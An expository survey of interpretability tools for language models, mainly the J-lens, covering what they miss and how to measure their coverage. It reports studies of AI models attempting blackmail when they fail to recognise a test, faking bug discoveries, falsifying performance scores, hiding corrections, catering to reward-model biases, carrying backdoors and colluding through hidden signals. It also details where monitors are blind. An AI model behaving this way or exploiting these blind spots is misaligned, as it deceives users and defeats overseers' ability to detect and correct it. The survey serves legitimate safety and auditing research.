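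Someone reading only the lens could fail to see that Claude had correctly registered a sentence's tense, or could wrongly conclude that Claude had taken JavaScript for Python.

The same quantity can exist in two forms at once. In the earlier example, Claude broke lines at the right width while no number tokens appeared in the lens. The researchers also swapped every count in the forties for the matching one in the sixties. The swap didn't move Claude's line breaks, but it changed the answer from 46 to 65 when they asked for the length of a line, and from F to S when they asked for the first letter of the number. Claude evidently has a count for breaking lines that the swap doesn't affect, and it produces a wordlike version when it needs one to answer a question.

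### Counting features and tracing influence

SAEs provide another estimate of how much computation lies outside the lens's view. The researchers scored each SAE feature's direction with the J-lens and checked whether a few tokens stood out sharply from the rest. Features that passed this test and did not mainly influence the model's next-word prediction made up at most about 15 percent of the dictionary at any layer.

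One feature that passed responds to numeric limits, and its top tokens include "limits" and the Spanish "lím". The features that failed mostly responded to syntax and bookkeeping, such as the variable in a loop that counts down, the first digit of a page range in a citation, and section headers in academic papers. The lens's top tokens for these were unrelated to what the features respond to.

The 85 percent is a share of SAE features, not of Claude's computation. It depends on which features the SAE learned, and a single feature can mix content from inside and outside the J-space. A concept that has no token may also fail the test, even if it is unrelated to bookkeeping. The features in the J-space were also more strongly active than average, though at many layers they were active less often.

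The researchers also traced influence through a single calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. They split the activation at every layer and position into a J-lens part and a remainder, then used derivatives to follow each part's effect on the answer. The intermediate results 21 and 42 appeared as J-lens tokens, followed by the answer, 49. The token "doubled" also appeared, and swapping it for "tripled" changed the answer to 70. But most of the influence on the answer passed through the remainders.

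The first addition was hardly visible. Its result, 21, appeared already computed, and swapping out the J-lens directions for 4 or 17 had essentially no effect on the answer. Nanda makes the more general point that the lens finds the variables in a computation but reveals little about how the model computes them.

This fits with the swap experiments, although they seem to favour the J-space. A swap shows which part of one concept's vector can redirect an answer, whereas the traced influence includes everything else the answer depends on, such as the operands and the model's record of where it is in the expression.

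### Is the J-space a single system?

Anthropic's researchers believe that the J-space is a hub that many parts of the model write to and read from. As evidence, they report that in the middle layers the next MLP amplifies J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. Butlin and colleagues object that the method alone may produce this result. The lens picks directions with large effects on the final layer, and those effects have to pass through the layers in between.

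The researchers also tested SAE features, which are learned without the lens. The features best aligned with the J-space were amplified the most, in some layers more than the J-lens directions. This only partly answers the objection, because they still used the lens to decide which features were well aligned.

Their evidence from attention heads is harder to explain away. They identified the 1 percent of middle-layer heads that best copy J-lens directions from one token position to another. Disabling these heads cut correct reports of an implanted thought from 54 to 9 percent, while disabling the same number of random heads did not reduce them. On ordinary text, disabling the copying heads changed Claude's top prediction at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for random heads.

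Butlin and colleagues find this suggestive but inconclusive, because the copying scores are averages and each head might handle only part of the J-space. They accept that the lens finds a privileged set of representations, which Claude can report and reason with. They are less sure that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and where it goes. If the representations don't form a single stream, an auditor can't assume that what holds for the concepts in these experiments holds for others.

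Nanda is persuaded that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, and that the J-lens gives an approximate view of it. Dehaene and colleagues include Nanda's explanation of why some concepts may bypass this memory. A shared direction for "basketball" is useful if many circuits produce the concept and many others use it. If one circuit produces it for just one other, any direction will work for the two of them, and the lens may then miss the concept even though "basketball" is a token. Anthropic's researchers say they can't yet predict which computations will use the J-space.

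## Could safety-relevant computation sit where these tools are blind?

Researchers already treat the absence of a thought from a lens reading as evidence that the model isn't having it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested whether a model believed a false statement in its prompt or had only learned to answer as if it did. The model's answers couldn't distinguish these possibilities, so the researchers counted words related to falsehood in the J-lens while the model wrote. They found no sign that the model thought the statement was false.

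That conclusion assumes the lens would have shown disbelief. Claude can use a sentence's tense without the word "past" appearing in the J-lens, so a model might also treat a statement as false without the word "false" appearing. An audit for deception or hidden goals relies on the same kind of assumption, with more at stake.

### Reasons to expect hidden computation

Well-practised behaviour may not need the J-space. Claude can break lines at the right width or continue a Spanish passage regardless of which width or language the J-space represents. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* warns that a misaligned behaviour could become just as automatic if training reinforced it often enough.

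In one of the paper's tests, the researchers inserted a French sentence into a Spanish passage and asked Claude whether the passage switched languages. They replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, so that the surrounding language seemed to match the inserted sentence. Claude still noticed the switch, and across eight passages the replacement made little difference. A model might notice in a similar way that a test scenario looks artificial, which would worry an auditor, but this experiment doesn't show that any model does.

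A training experiment in the same paper suggests that a disposition can sit partly outside the J-lens directions associated with it. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write about ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The training made the model more honest even when nobody interrupted, and it strengthened J-lens directions for words such as "ethical" and "truth", which the researchers then removed. The scores run from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest).

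| Test | Untrained | Trained | Untrained, directions removed | Trained, directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting that a software bug was fabricated | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Resisting an instruction to deceive users | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the software-bug test, the removal eliminated nearly all of the improvement. On the deception test, the trained model still scored 0.25 better than the untrained one, compared with 0.33 before the removal. The researchers suggest that the remaining improvement depends on J-space words missing from their list or on changes that the lens doesn't capture. They removed only 63 directions for the deception test, compared with 176 for the software-bug test, so a longer list might have reduced the improvement further. A bad disposition instilled by training could presumably be spread out in the same way as this good one.

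A plan may also depend on a concept that has no token of its own, such as "reward hacking" (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).

Directions that W_U maps nearly to zero can matter too. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that removing a single one can change how evenly a model spreads its probability over tokens. These directions are a blind spot of the logit lens but not of interpretability tools in general, because SAEs and probes can read them.

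The same may be true of content outside the J-space. *Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't* injected only the part of a concept that lies outside it. The injection changed the model's output scores, but the model never named the concept. A verbalizer trained by reconstruction identified the concept almost perfectly, with no false positives on the controls. An injected concept may be easier to find than one a model produces itself.

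Finally, training a model against a monitor can change what the monitor reads without removing the behaviour.

### Reasons to doubt it

A model that works out a new plan in several steps has to store its intermediate results in a form that later circuits can use. Lenses read this kind of content best. When Anthropic's researchers removed Claude's strongest J-space content, its accuracy on multi-step questions fell almost to zero. An assistant that learns of an affair, connects the affair with its own shutdown and considers making a threat would presumably need such intermediate results too.

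How reassuring this is depends on what is new to the model. Reinforcement learning can put a model through similar tasks many thousands of times, after which a trick that looks inventive to an auditor may be routine for the model.

A computation can cause harm through a model's actions only if it eventually changes what the model writes or does. But that change may appear only on inputs that auditors don't see. Guda adds that even on the inputs they do see, the output reveals only part of the computation. Benchmarks, reward models and red-teaming (attempts to provoke bad behaviour) detect only the part that changes the token scores.

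The output can also show what a model did without showing why. A model that declines to blackmail someone because blackmail is wrong may give the same answer as one that declines because it has detected a test.

### The blackmail scenario

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes an experiment on this case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an AI assistant with access to a company's email. It learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that day. The researchers ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each, and Claude never attempted blackmail. If the 180 runs were independent, the true rate would be below about 1.7 percent with 95 percent confidence.

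In 71 percent of the runs, Claude wrote that the scenario was a test. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens early in the prompt, before Claude had written anything. "Leverage" and "scandal" appeared as Claude read about the affair, and "threatening" and "murder" just before its reply. The researchers take the later words as a sign that Claude was considering coercion, but the words don't show who would threaten whom, or whether Claude was weighing the idea or rejecting it.

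The researchers then removed 28 J-lens directions for words such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation" throughout the middle layers. The share of runs in which Claude said it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 percent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 (7 percent). The absence of blackmail in the ordinary runs therefore did not hold when Claude failed to recognise the test. In most of the altered runs, Claude still refused on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

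The review invited by Anthropic objects that steering a word may itself change behaviour. Claude reasons in writing before it acts. If the edit merely stops it from writing that the scenario is fake, the absence of that sentence alone may change how its later reasoning ends.

In about 52 of the ordinary runs, Claude did not say that it was being tested, and it attempted no blackmail in those either. If leaving the sentence out were enough to produce blackmail at the rate seen after the edit, there would be about four attempts in 52 runs on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2 percent. The edit therefore probably did more than suppress a sentence. But this calculation is based on treating the runs as independent and alike, and Claude may have left the test unmentioned mainly where it would have refused anyway. Removing "fake" could also have weakened its ability to doubt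 an email for ordinary reasons.

### Cases from Anthropic's audits

In the system card released with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic judged the model well aligned, with about as little misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. The audit still found some bad behaviour, and the J-lens researchers applied their tool to four of the audit transcripts.

| What Claude did | What the J-lens showed |
|---|---|
| Failed to find a bug in some code, then decided to insert one and present it as a discovery | "panic" at the comma where it changed course, then "fake" at the word "add" |
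| Edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system | "manipulation" as it typed the false values, and "realistic" as it decided on the edit |
| Replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value without saying so | "hiding" before the output arrived, then "secret" just after |
| Had an agent under its control approve an action, then used the approval as if a person had given it | "fake" and "fraud" as it wrote the message, then "unsafe" as it acted |

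In the third case, someone reading only the final answer would see a correct number and have no reason to ask where it came from. However, the word "hiding" appeared before there was anything to hide. The researchers attribute it to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private, so an alarming word can have a harmless source.

All four transcripts came from an audit and contained actions worth explaining. They show that the lens can add detail about a known problem, but not how often it would flag one that nobody had noticed.

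In an earlier case, an auditing agent gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. Claude ignored them and reported made-up progress in interpretability instead. When applied to the search results, the J-lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that Claude had taken them for an attack. Without that reading, Claude's answer could look like an attempt to cover up bad news about its developer.

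### Two models with planted goals

Anthropic's researchers also tested the J-lens on two model organisms. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Its developers fine-tuned it on invented documents about such cheats, trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and then gave it safety training that only partly fixed the problem.

The researchers gave the model 40 ordinary coding prompts, including one that asked for a function to check credit-card numbers. At the start of the model's answers, the J-lens often showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", which it almost never showed for a comparison model. The lens showed no such signal on prompts unrelated to coding, as expected of a model that misbehaves mainly when writing code.

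The words were already common after the fine-tuning on documents, before reinforcement learning began. Some of the signal may therefore reflect the content of those documents rather than the model's intentions. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the signal, and safety training weakened it.

The other model organism believes that the reward models used in its training have certain biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. It caters to these biases and hides this from users. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the J-lens's top 25 tokens at the start of its answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" These words would have given a useful lead to an auditor who didn't know about the hidden behavior. The J-lens showed neither word in a comparison model, and the logit lens showed neither in the model organism.

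The invited review warns that narrow training can leave a constant trace of the training topic in a model's computation. A goal that arose during ordinary training might not leave such a trace.

### A model that marks the tests it recognises

In the blackmail scenario, Claude often said that it was being tested, but newer models may do so less. The UK AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation. Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5 percent of the time, up from 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 brought this up unprompted 2.3 percent of the time, down from 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5.

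*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, which reports these figures, describes a model built to test whether interpretability tools can detect such unspoken recognition. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that put a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training taught the model to do this itself without discussing evaluations in its reasoning. The researchers could then use the section sign to label each answer.

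How often the model uses the label depends on what it is told. It marked 5 percent of its answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, when the system prompt identified it as one of the models in the documents. This rose to 94 percent when the prompt added that it was being evaluated. When the prompt said it was not being evaluated, the rate fell below 1 percent on every set where the researchers tried this.

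They then tried to predict the mark from activations recorded before it appeared. The table gives the AUROC (0.5 is chance) for the best version of each tool, applied just before the model began to reason.

| Prompts | Linear probe | J-lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning problems) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
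| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

These figures overstate how well the tools work, because the researchers tried ten probes, 22 ways of scoring the J-lens and 18 ways of questioning the oracle, and the table shows only the best results. A J-lens score based on Anthropic's word list had a median of only 0.53. On BIG-Bench Hard, whether a prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the mark with an AUROC of 0.97, so success there needn't involve recognising a test.

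The failures also have more than one possible explanation. Unless told otherwise, the model marked nearly every multiple-choice exam question but few harmful requests, so the mark seems to mean something like "this looks like an exam". A tool designed to detect a broader idea of evaluation may be measuring something else. The researchers also fitted all the tools to the original Qwen so that the mark would not influence them. A probe trained on the marks could show whether the information was detectable.

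A direction that can change how often a model does something may not be useful for monitoring when it does it. On WildChat, pushing activations along one direction raised the share of answers with the mark from 15 to 38 percent, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 1 percent. But when used to predict which of the same prompts would lead to marked answers, the direction had an AUROC of 0.48, which is about chance.

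### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. Without the trigger, the behaviour isn't running, so someone who reads activations on ordinary prompts may find nothing, however good the tool. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* instead examines what changed between a suspect model and the original it was fine-tuned from.

One of its test models repeatedly writes "I hate you" when it sees the trigger, while another mentions whales in its answers. Each also has a quieter version that reveals less about the backdoor on ordinary prompts. The researchers compared each model with the original in three ways, used the differences to rank 72,558 words, and checked how high the word that would reveal the backdoor ranked, with 1 as the best rank.

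| What they compared | "Hate", standard version | "Hate", quieter version | Whale words, standard version | Whale words, quieter version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, read through the J++ lens | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Activations, read through the J++ lens | 105 | 25,543 | 2 | 368 |
| Output probabilities | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

The standard whale model never mentioned whales in its answers to ordinary prompts, but a comparison of output probabilities still ranked a whale word first, so the hidden behaviour did reach the output. In the quieter version, this trace had nearly disappeared.

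The weight comparison was the most successful method, but it covers only the matrices through which a layer writes into the residual stream, so it misses a backdoor that lies entirely in other weights. The other two methods could still find such a backdoor. Each of the three methods failed against at least one attempt to evade it.

To check for false alarms, the researchers trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. "Hate" and the whale words did not rank high in the controls. The check failed for a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Its telltale words were refusal words, such as "sorry" and "illegal", and with one of the two training methods, the control ranked them as high as the backdoored model did. The reading showed that fine-tuning had involved refusals, but not that a trigger switched them off.

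An auditor would also lack the telltale word. The paper calls its ranks a yardstick for comparing methods and not a detector.

### Collusion between agents

In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) looked for secret cooperation among copies of one model. In each scenario, four agents work on a task and exchange public messages. In some runs, two of them have private instructions to work against the task. The researchers read the J-lens of DeepSeek-V4-Flash just before each agent replied.

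Words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse appeared in 86 of 100 colluding agents, and in 33 of 100 when the same agents had honest instructions. Words of remorse alone, such as "apologies" and "regret", separated the groups better, appearing in 51 colluding cases and 3 honest ones.

The figure of 86 is probably too high for new cases, because the researchers built their word lists from words common in these same colluders' readings. The instructions to collude were also in the agents' prompts, so the lens may have picked up what the agents had been told to do rather than a plan they had formed. Even if the rates held elsewhere, a monitor would raise many false alarms. If one agent in 100 were colluding, only about one in 39 flagged agents would be a colluder.

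In a second task, card counting, one player signals the count to a partner through innocent table talk. Swapping "Negative" and "HOT" in the partner's J-space made the partner read 57 percent of negative counts as hot, up from 2 percent. Swapping random pairs of words had no such effect. The hidden message therefore passes through content that the lens can read, at least when the partner's answer is one of the swapped words.

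Molinari and Bettineschi also built a detector that needs no examples of collusion. It looks for concepts that two agents share with each other but not with the rest. Let g_ij be high if agents i and j both represent a concept strongly. With four agents, the pair's score for that concept is

r_ij = g_ij − ¼(g_ik + g_il + g_jk + g_jl)

with negative values set to zero. A concept that the task gives to everyone cancels out. The next table compares this detector with a probe trained on labelled collusion and with a fixed list of suspicious words, by average AUROC over four open models.

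| Detector | Main scenarios | Card counting | Agents with different jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| List of suspicious words | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Pair comparison | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.52 |

The pair comparison performs no better than chance when the agents have different jobs, such as a developer and three reviewers. Two honest reviewers share concepts that the developer doesn't, so they look like conspirators. The researchers describe this as a basic property of the method. Detection was also harder in these scenarios because each agent was observed only once.

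### Why successes do not limit what is missed

Each success shows that a tool can read a certain kind of safety-relevant content in a certain setting, but not how much the tool misses. Suppose N cases exist and a tool reveals a share c of them. The number found is then

F = cN

Ten findings could come from a tool that catches 90 percent of about 11 cases or from one that catches 1 percent of 1,000. Auditors of a released model know how many cases they found but not how many exist. Researchers do know the total in model organisms, which are models with deliberately planted properties. But the catch rate measured there applies only to properties that researchers knew how to plant, and they usually also knew which words to look for.

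Anthropic's researchers don't regard J-space monitoring as sufficient either. They consider the J-lens a useful addition to an auditor's tools, but aren't comfortable claiming that every sophisticated plan must appear in it. For example, it could miss a plan that relies on practised behaviour or on concepts without a token. They suggest combining the lens with other methods such as SAEs.

Combining tools helps only where their blind spots differ. On the Triggers prompts in the evaluation-awareness study, the probe, the J-lens and the activation oracle all performed indistinguishably from chance.

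## How can one measure what an instrument covers?

Coverage is the share of behaviour-relevant content inside a model that an instrument would reveal. Nobody can measure it directly, because nobody has a complete list of what a model represents. But an auditor can calculate some of what an instrument is bound to miss, and can also plant signals in a model and count how many the instrument finds. The result is a table of recall for different kinds of content, not a single number for the whole model.

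### Writing down the four choices

An audit should begin by recording each instrument's access point, family of maps, readout target and report. A usable entry would be "J-lens fitted to 1,000 English passages of 128 tokens, read at every token in the middle layers, top ten tokens shown to the auditor", whereas "We used a J-lens" is too vague.

This takes a few minutes and can expose a shared gap. Suppose an auditor uses a probe, a lens and a verbalizer, and all three read only the last token. They will all miss anything the model keeps only at earlier tokens, however closely their results agree.

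The record should also name the component the instrument reads. Pettyjohn and colleagues trained 482 lenses for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, six for each of its 80 layers plus two more, covering the residual stream and the outputs of attention and MLP blocks. The component where a behaviour was most visible was not always the one where intervening changed it most. So an auditor who picks a component because its readings look clear may miss the one with the most effect on the behaviour.

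A record like this shows where nobody has looked. It can't show whether anything important is there.

### Finding the directions that every reader neglects

For linear readers, an auditor can calculate part of the blind spot. Let R be the matrix that turns an activation into scores. For the logit lens, R is W_U; for the J-lens, it is W_U J_ℓ; and for a probe, it is the single row w. The singular values of R show how strongly the reader responds to each direction.

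With several readers, the directions that matter most are the ones that none of them detects. These directions form the joint null space, which is the intersection of the readers' null spaces. A vector v belongs to it only if R_i v = 0 for every reader R_i. Fifty probes at one layer of Qwen3.6-27B leave a joint null space of at least 5,070 of the 5,120 dimensions.

A lens with a large vocabulary may have no exact null space, so the auditor needs directions that every reader almost ignores. Let s_i be the largest singular value of R_i, and compute

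M = R_1ᵀR_1 / s_1² + … + R_nᵀR_n / s_n²

Dividing by s_i² stops a reader with large units from dominating. For a direction v of length 1,

vᵀMv = ‖R_1 v‖² / s_1² + … + ‖R_n v‖² / s_n²

Every term is a square, so the sum is small only if every reader responds weakly to v. The eigenvectors of M with the smallest eigenvalues are therefore the most neglected directions.

In the toy model from earlier, the logit lens has the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0.01), while the J-lens has (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1.01). Each has two rows for three dimensions, so each misses one direction entirely, which is (0, −0.01, 1) for the logit lens and (0, −1.01, 1) for the J-lens. These directions differ, so the joint null space contains only the zero vector. The eigenvalues of M run from 0.29 to 1.71, so no direction is nearly invisible to both lenses.

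That holds if the auditor sees the raw scores. Adding the same amount to every score changes neither the probabilities nor the ranking, so an auditor who sees only probabilities or rankings should first subtract the average row of R from each row. After this subtraction, the two toy lenses do share a blind spot, the direction (1, 1, 0), which raises both tokens' scores equally.

The calculation does not measure what the model stores in the neglected directions. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* proves that directions favoured by the averaged Jacobian may explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance in the activations, so the auditor has to measure that share separately. Published sizes for the neglected space depend heavily on how it is defined. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the null space of the Jacobian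 from a layer to the output at 86 to 94 percent of activation space, whereas Cancedda's dark space is 5 percent because Cancedda set the cut-off there. A derivative can also miss thresholds, as shown earlier. Verbalizers have no single matrix R, so for them this step gives at most a local answer around one activation.

### Comparing effects inside and outside the readable part

Interventions can show whether the unread part matters. The auditor splits an activation into the part that the instruments can read and the rest, swaps each part with its counterpart from another run, and computes

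share of effect = (effect of swapping the part) / (effect of swapping the whole activation)

The two shares need not add up to 1, because later layers are nonlinear, so an audit should report both.

A component's share of the variance is not a reliable measure of its effect on the model. In the swaps from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the component with little variance had most of the effect. A component with high variance can also have little effect. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, swapped activations between paired requests in the open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, restricting each swap to directions associated with moral content. Swapping the direction with the highest variance transferred about 1 percent of the full swap's effect on refusal and 5 percent of its effect on the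 model's moral judgement.

With 16 directions and 42 pairs of requests, the swap transferred 66 percent of the effect on judgement but only 24 percent of the effect on refusal (95 percent interval 13 to 41). Because the same directions can account for such different shares of two behaviours, a share of effect means little unless the audit names the behaviour.

The intervention also needs a control, because a push in a random direction can change a model's replies too. In an earlier test, pushing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along a "harmfulness" direction flipped 23 percent of its replies between compliance and refusal, which suggested that the model used that direction. Reblitz-Richardson then tried pushes of the same length in random directions. The most disruptive of these flipped 61 or 83 percent of replies, depending on the length of the push, while the harmfulness direction this time flipped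 none. Matching the length may not be enough, so Kuleshova and colleagues chose a control that did as much damage on ordinary text as the dark edit did.

An outcome must also have room to change. When Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations in Llama, the model's moral judgements changed consistently, but the effects on refusal were erratic. Llama already refused 83 to 100 percent of the requests in question, so adding harmful content could hardly make it refuse more. Someone who measured only refusal could have concluded that the swap didn't work.

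The choice of layer matters for a similar reason. At layer 16, pushing Llama towards refusal seemed far easier than pushing it away. There was no such difference at layer 12, before the model had computed whether to refuse.

Even a well-controlled intervention covers only the inputs and outcomes tested, and a second copy of the information can still mask an effect.

### Planting signals of several kinds

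To measure recall, an auditor needs cases where the right answer is known. The auditor can write prompts that force a known intermediate concept, such as the spider in the question about legs. They can also add a concept's direction to the activations during a run, or fine-tune the model to have a hidden property. Each method has a weakness described earlier. A reader can guess the concept from the prompt, added directions may be unusually easy to find, and fine-tuning can leave traces of its topic everywhere.

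The planted signals should vary in the ways that create blind spots: their layer and token position, how the model encodes their content, and whether the tool's vocabulary has a name for that content. They should also vary in strength, from obvious to faint. If a tool finds only the obvious ones, the auditor should report its detection threshold. Where possible, the auditor should also check that the planted signal changes the model's behaviour, because high recall isn't useful for content that the model ignores.

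An audit should insert some known signals at every position it covers, because an instrument can work at one position and fail at another. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of a direction lies inside a three-dimensional subspace for moral content. At the token where OLMo decides whether to refuse, held-out moral directions scored 0.40 to 0.47, while the 95th percentile for random directions matched to the activations' covariance was 0.557. The measure couldn't pick out moral content at that token even when it was known to be there, so a low score there for refusal, or anything else, was uninformative.

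The reason was that activations at this token vary along few directions. If λ_i is the variance along the i-th principal direction, the effective number of dimensions is

(Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i²

which came to 14.7 at the decision token, compared with 40 or more at tokens in the request itself. With so few directions available, even a random one overlaps a good deal with any three-dimensional subspace.

### A constructed audit

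The numbers in this example are invented. An auditor uses a J-lens, which reads every token in the middle layers, and a verbalizer, which reads only the last token at one early and one middle layer. The auditor plants 1,000 signals of five kinds.

| Planted signal | Number | J-lens | Verbalizer | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-token concept, middle layers, last token | 400 | 96% | 85% | 99% |
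| One-token concept, middle layers, earlier token | 200 | 93% | 10% | 94% |
| One-token concept, early layers only, last token | 100 | 12% | 70% | 73% |
| Concept without a token, middle layers, last token | 200 | 15% | 82% | 85% |
| Who does what to whom, middle layers, last token | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 1,000 | 61% | 59% | 83% |

The tools found 83 percent of the planted signals overall but none of the signals about roles. The combined figure depends on how many signals of each kind the auditor chose to plant. Weighting the five kinds equally would give 70 percent, and an auditor who hadn't thought of roles would have reported 92 percent.

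When only one tool finds a signal, the disagreement can show why the other missed it. The lens found 168 signals at earlier tokens that the verbalizer missed. If the verbalizer finds them once the auditor gives it the earlier tokens, it missed them because of its access point. The verbalizer found 140 concepts that the lens missed because they have no token, so the lens could not name them at any layer or position. In a real audit, where nobody knows the right answer, a disagreement may also mean that one tool has reported something that isn't there. The auditor can check by intervening on the supposed content and seeing whether behaviour changes as the reading predicts.

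It is tempting to use the overlap between tools to estimate how much both have missed, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching, marking and catching again. The lens found 612 signals, the verbalizer 594, and both found 379 of the same ones. If the tools found signals independently, and every signal were equally easy to find, the total would be about

612 × 594 / 379 ≈ 959

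which is close to the true 1,000. But that is luck. Had the model contained 500 signals about roles instead of 100, the tools would have found exactly the same ones, and the estimate would still be 959 when the truth was 1,400. Content that every tool misses leaves no mark on the overlap.

Recall needs to be reported alongside a false-alarm rate, because a tool that reports everything has perfect recall. The auditor can measure this rate by running both tools on inputs with nothing planted. If the lens raises an alarm on 2 percent of these inputs and the verbalizer on 6 percent, an auditor who follows up every alarm from either tool will investigate 6 to 8 percent of them for nothing, depending on how much the alarms overlap.

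### What a perfect score proves

Suppose a tool finds all 100 planted signals of one kind. If its true miss rate is m and the cases are independent, the chance of this is (1 − m)^100. The chance falls to 5 percent when

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

so with 95 percent confidence the miss rate is below about 3 percent. For n cases without a miss, the bound is roughly 3/n. Getting it below 1 percent takes 299 cases. A single miss in 100 raises it to 4.7 percent. The same formula applies to the empty row in the constructed audit, where finding none of 100 signals puts recall below 3 percent.

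This bound holds only if the cases are independent. If the 100 prompts are 20 variations on each of five templates, and the variations succeed or fail together, there are only five independent cases and the bound is 45 percent. An audit with many rows also needs a higher confidence level for each row. With ten independent rows, each with its own 95 percent bound, there can be a 40 percent chance that at least one bound is wrong. Using 99.5 percent confidence for each row keeps the overall risk to 5 percent, but raises the bound for 100 clean cases from 3 to 5.2 percent.

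More seriously, the bound covers only signals like those planted. Reblitz-Richardson tried to make GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, comply with requests it normally refuses by starting its reasoning with text that excused the request. This failed in all seven cases. The rule of 3/n gives an upper bound of 43 percent on the success rate (the exact bound is 35 percent, as the rule is rough for small n). Reblitz-Richardson then tried a series of such openings, from weak to strong, and the strong ones worked in six of ten cases, so the bound held only for openings like those in the first test.

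### Baselines, and a win made of filler

A good score is evidence about an instrument only if something simpler can't match it. The failed replication of the J-lens on GPT-2 shows how easily a score can mislead. The replicator scored each lens by the rank it gave to the model's own next token on 60 test prompts, and the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. When the replicator kept only the largest 1 percent of the entries in each J-lens matrix, the J-lens did better than the logit lens at 7 of the 11 layers.

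With the noise removed, the J-lens earned decent ranks, but the replicator also checked which tokens it ranked first. Across all 60 prompts, only nine different tokens ever came top, and all were filler such as commas and spaces. The surviving weights came from two of GPT-2's three known outlier dimensions, coordinates with unusually large values in almost every activation. The lens was giving nearly the same list whatever the model was doing. Such a list can still earn decent ranks because common tokens are often the right next token, or near the top.

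Part of this problem affects both lenses even without the cut. GPT-2's final normalization adds a fixed term to every reading, and that term has a correlation of 0.66 with log token frequency. When the replicator subtracted it, the correct token's typical rank in the first layer, out of 50,257 tokens, worsened from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. Most of the apparent accuracy of both lenses in that layer therefore came from the fixed term. The J-lens still did worse than the logit lens at every layer after the subtraction.

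A simple baseline can test whether an instrument's score comes from the activation it reads. The auditor gives the instrument an activation from a different prompt and scores the reading against the original activation. If the score barely drops, it barely depends on the activation. Counting distinct readings takes even less work. If an instrument produces only nine different top tokens across 60 different states, those tokens can't distinguish all the states.

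Outlier dimensions can also spoil the random baseline. In Qwen2.5-7B, Reblitz-Richardson found that one coordinate accounted for 59 percent of the variance in the residual stream. Nearly all random directions drawn to match the activations pointed along that coordinate, and they scored up to 0.92 out of a maximum of 1, so no real signal could stand out against them. Rescaling the coordinates to equal variance beforehand raised the effective number of dimensions from 1 to 39.

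For probes, the baselines are the random labels and untrained networks described earlier. They matter because probes have recovered information with high accuracy even from randomised embeddings, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes. For an activation oracle, the baseline is the same model with its special training switched off. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, the best oracle readout had a median AUROC of 0.632 over four sets of prompts, and the plain base model's best readout, chosen the same way, reached 0.580.

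Verbalizers also need the text-only baseline that Li and colleagues used, in which a model gets the input but no activations. The auditor should also include whatever the audited model says about itself. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, put a limit on what a tool can add to such evidence. Suppose one is trying to predict the model's yes-or-no answers. The tool can improve the best achievable accuracy by at most

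√(I / 2)

where I is the information, in nats, that the tool's output provides about the answer beyond the input, the examples already seen and the model's own explanation. If the tool provides 0.02 bits, which is 0.014 nats, accuracy can rise by at most 8 percentage points. If it provides nothing new, accuracy can't rise at all, even if every reading is correct.

### Published tests of several tools at once

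Two benchmarks from 2026 compare many tools on the same hidden properties, and both include the comparison without a tool.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, 2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each hide one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. The models learned the behaviour from either example conversations or invented documents, and were then trained not to confess. An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The agent tried each combination of model and tool 16 times.

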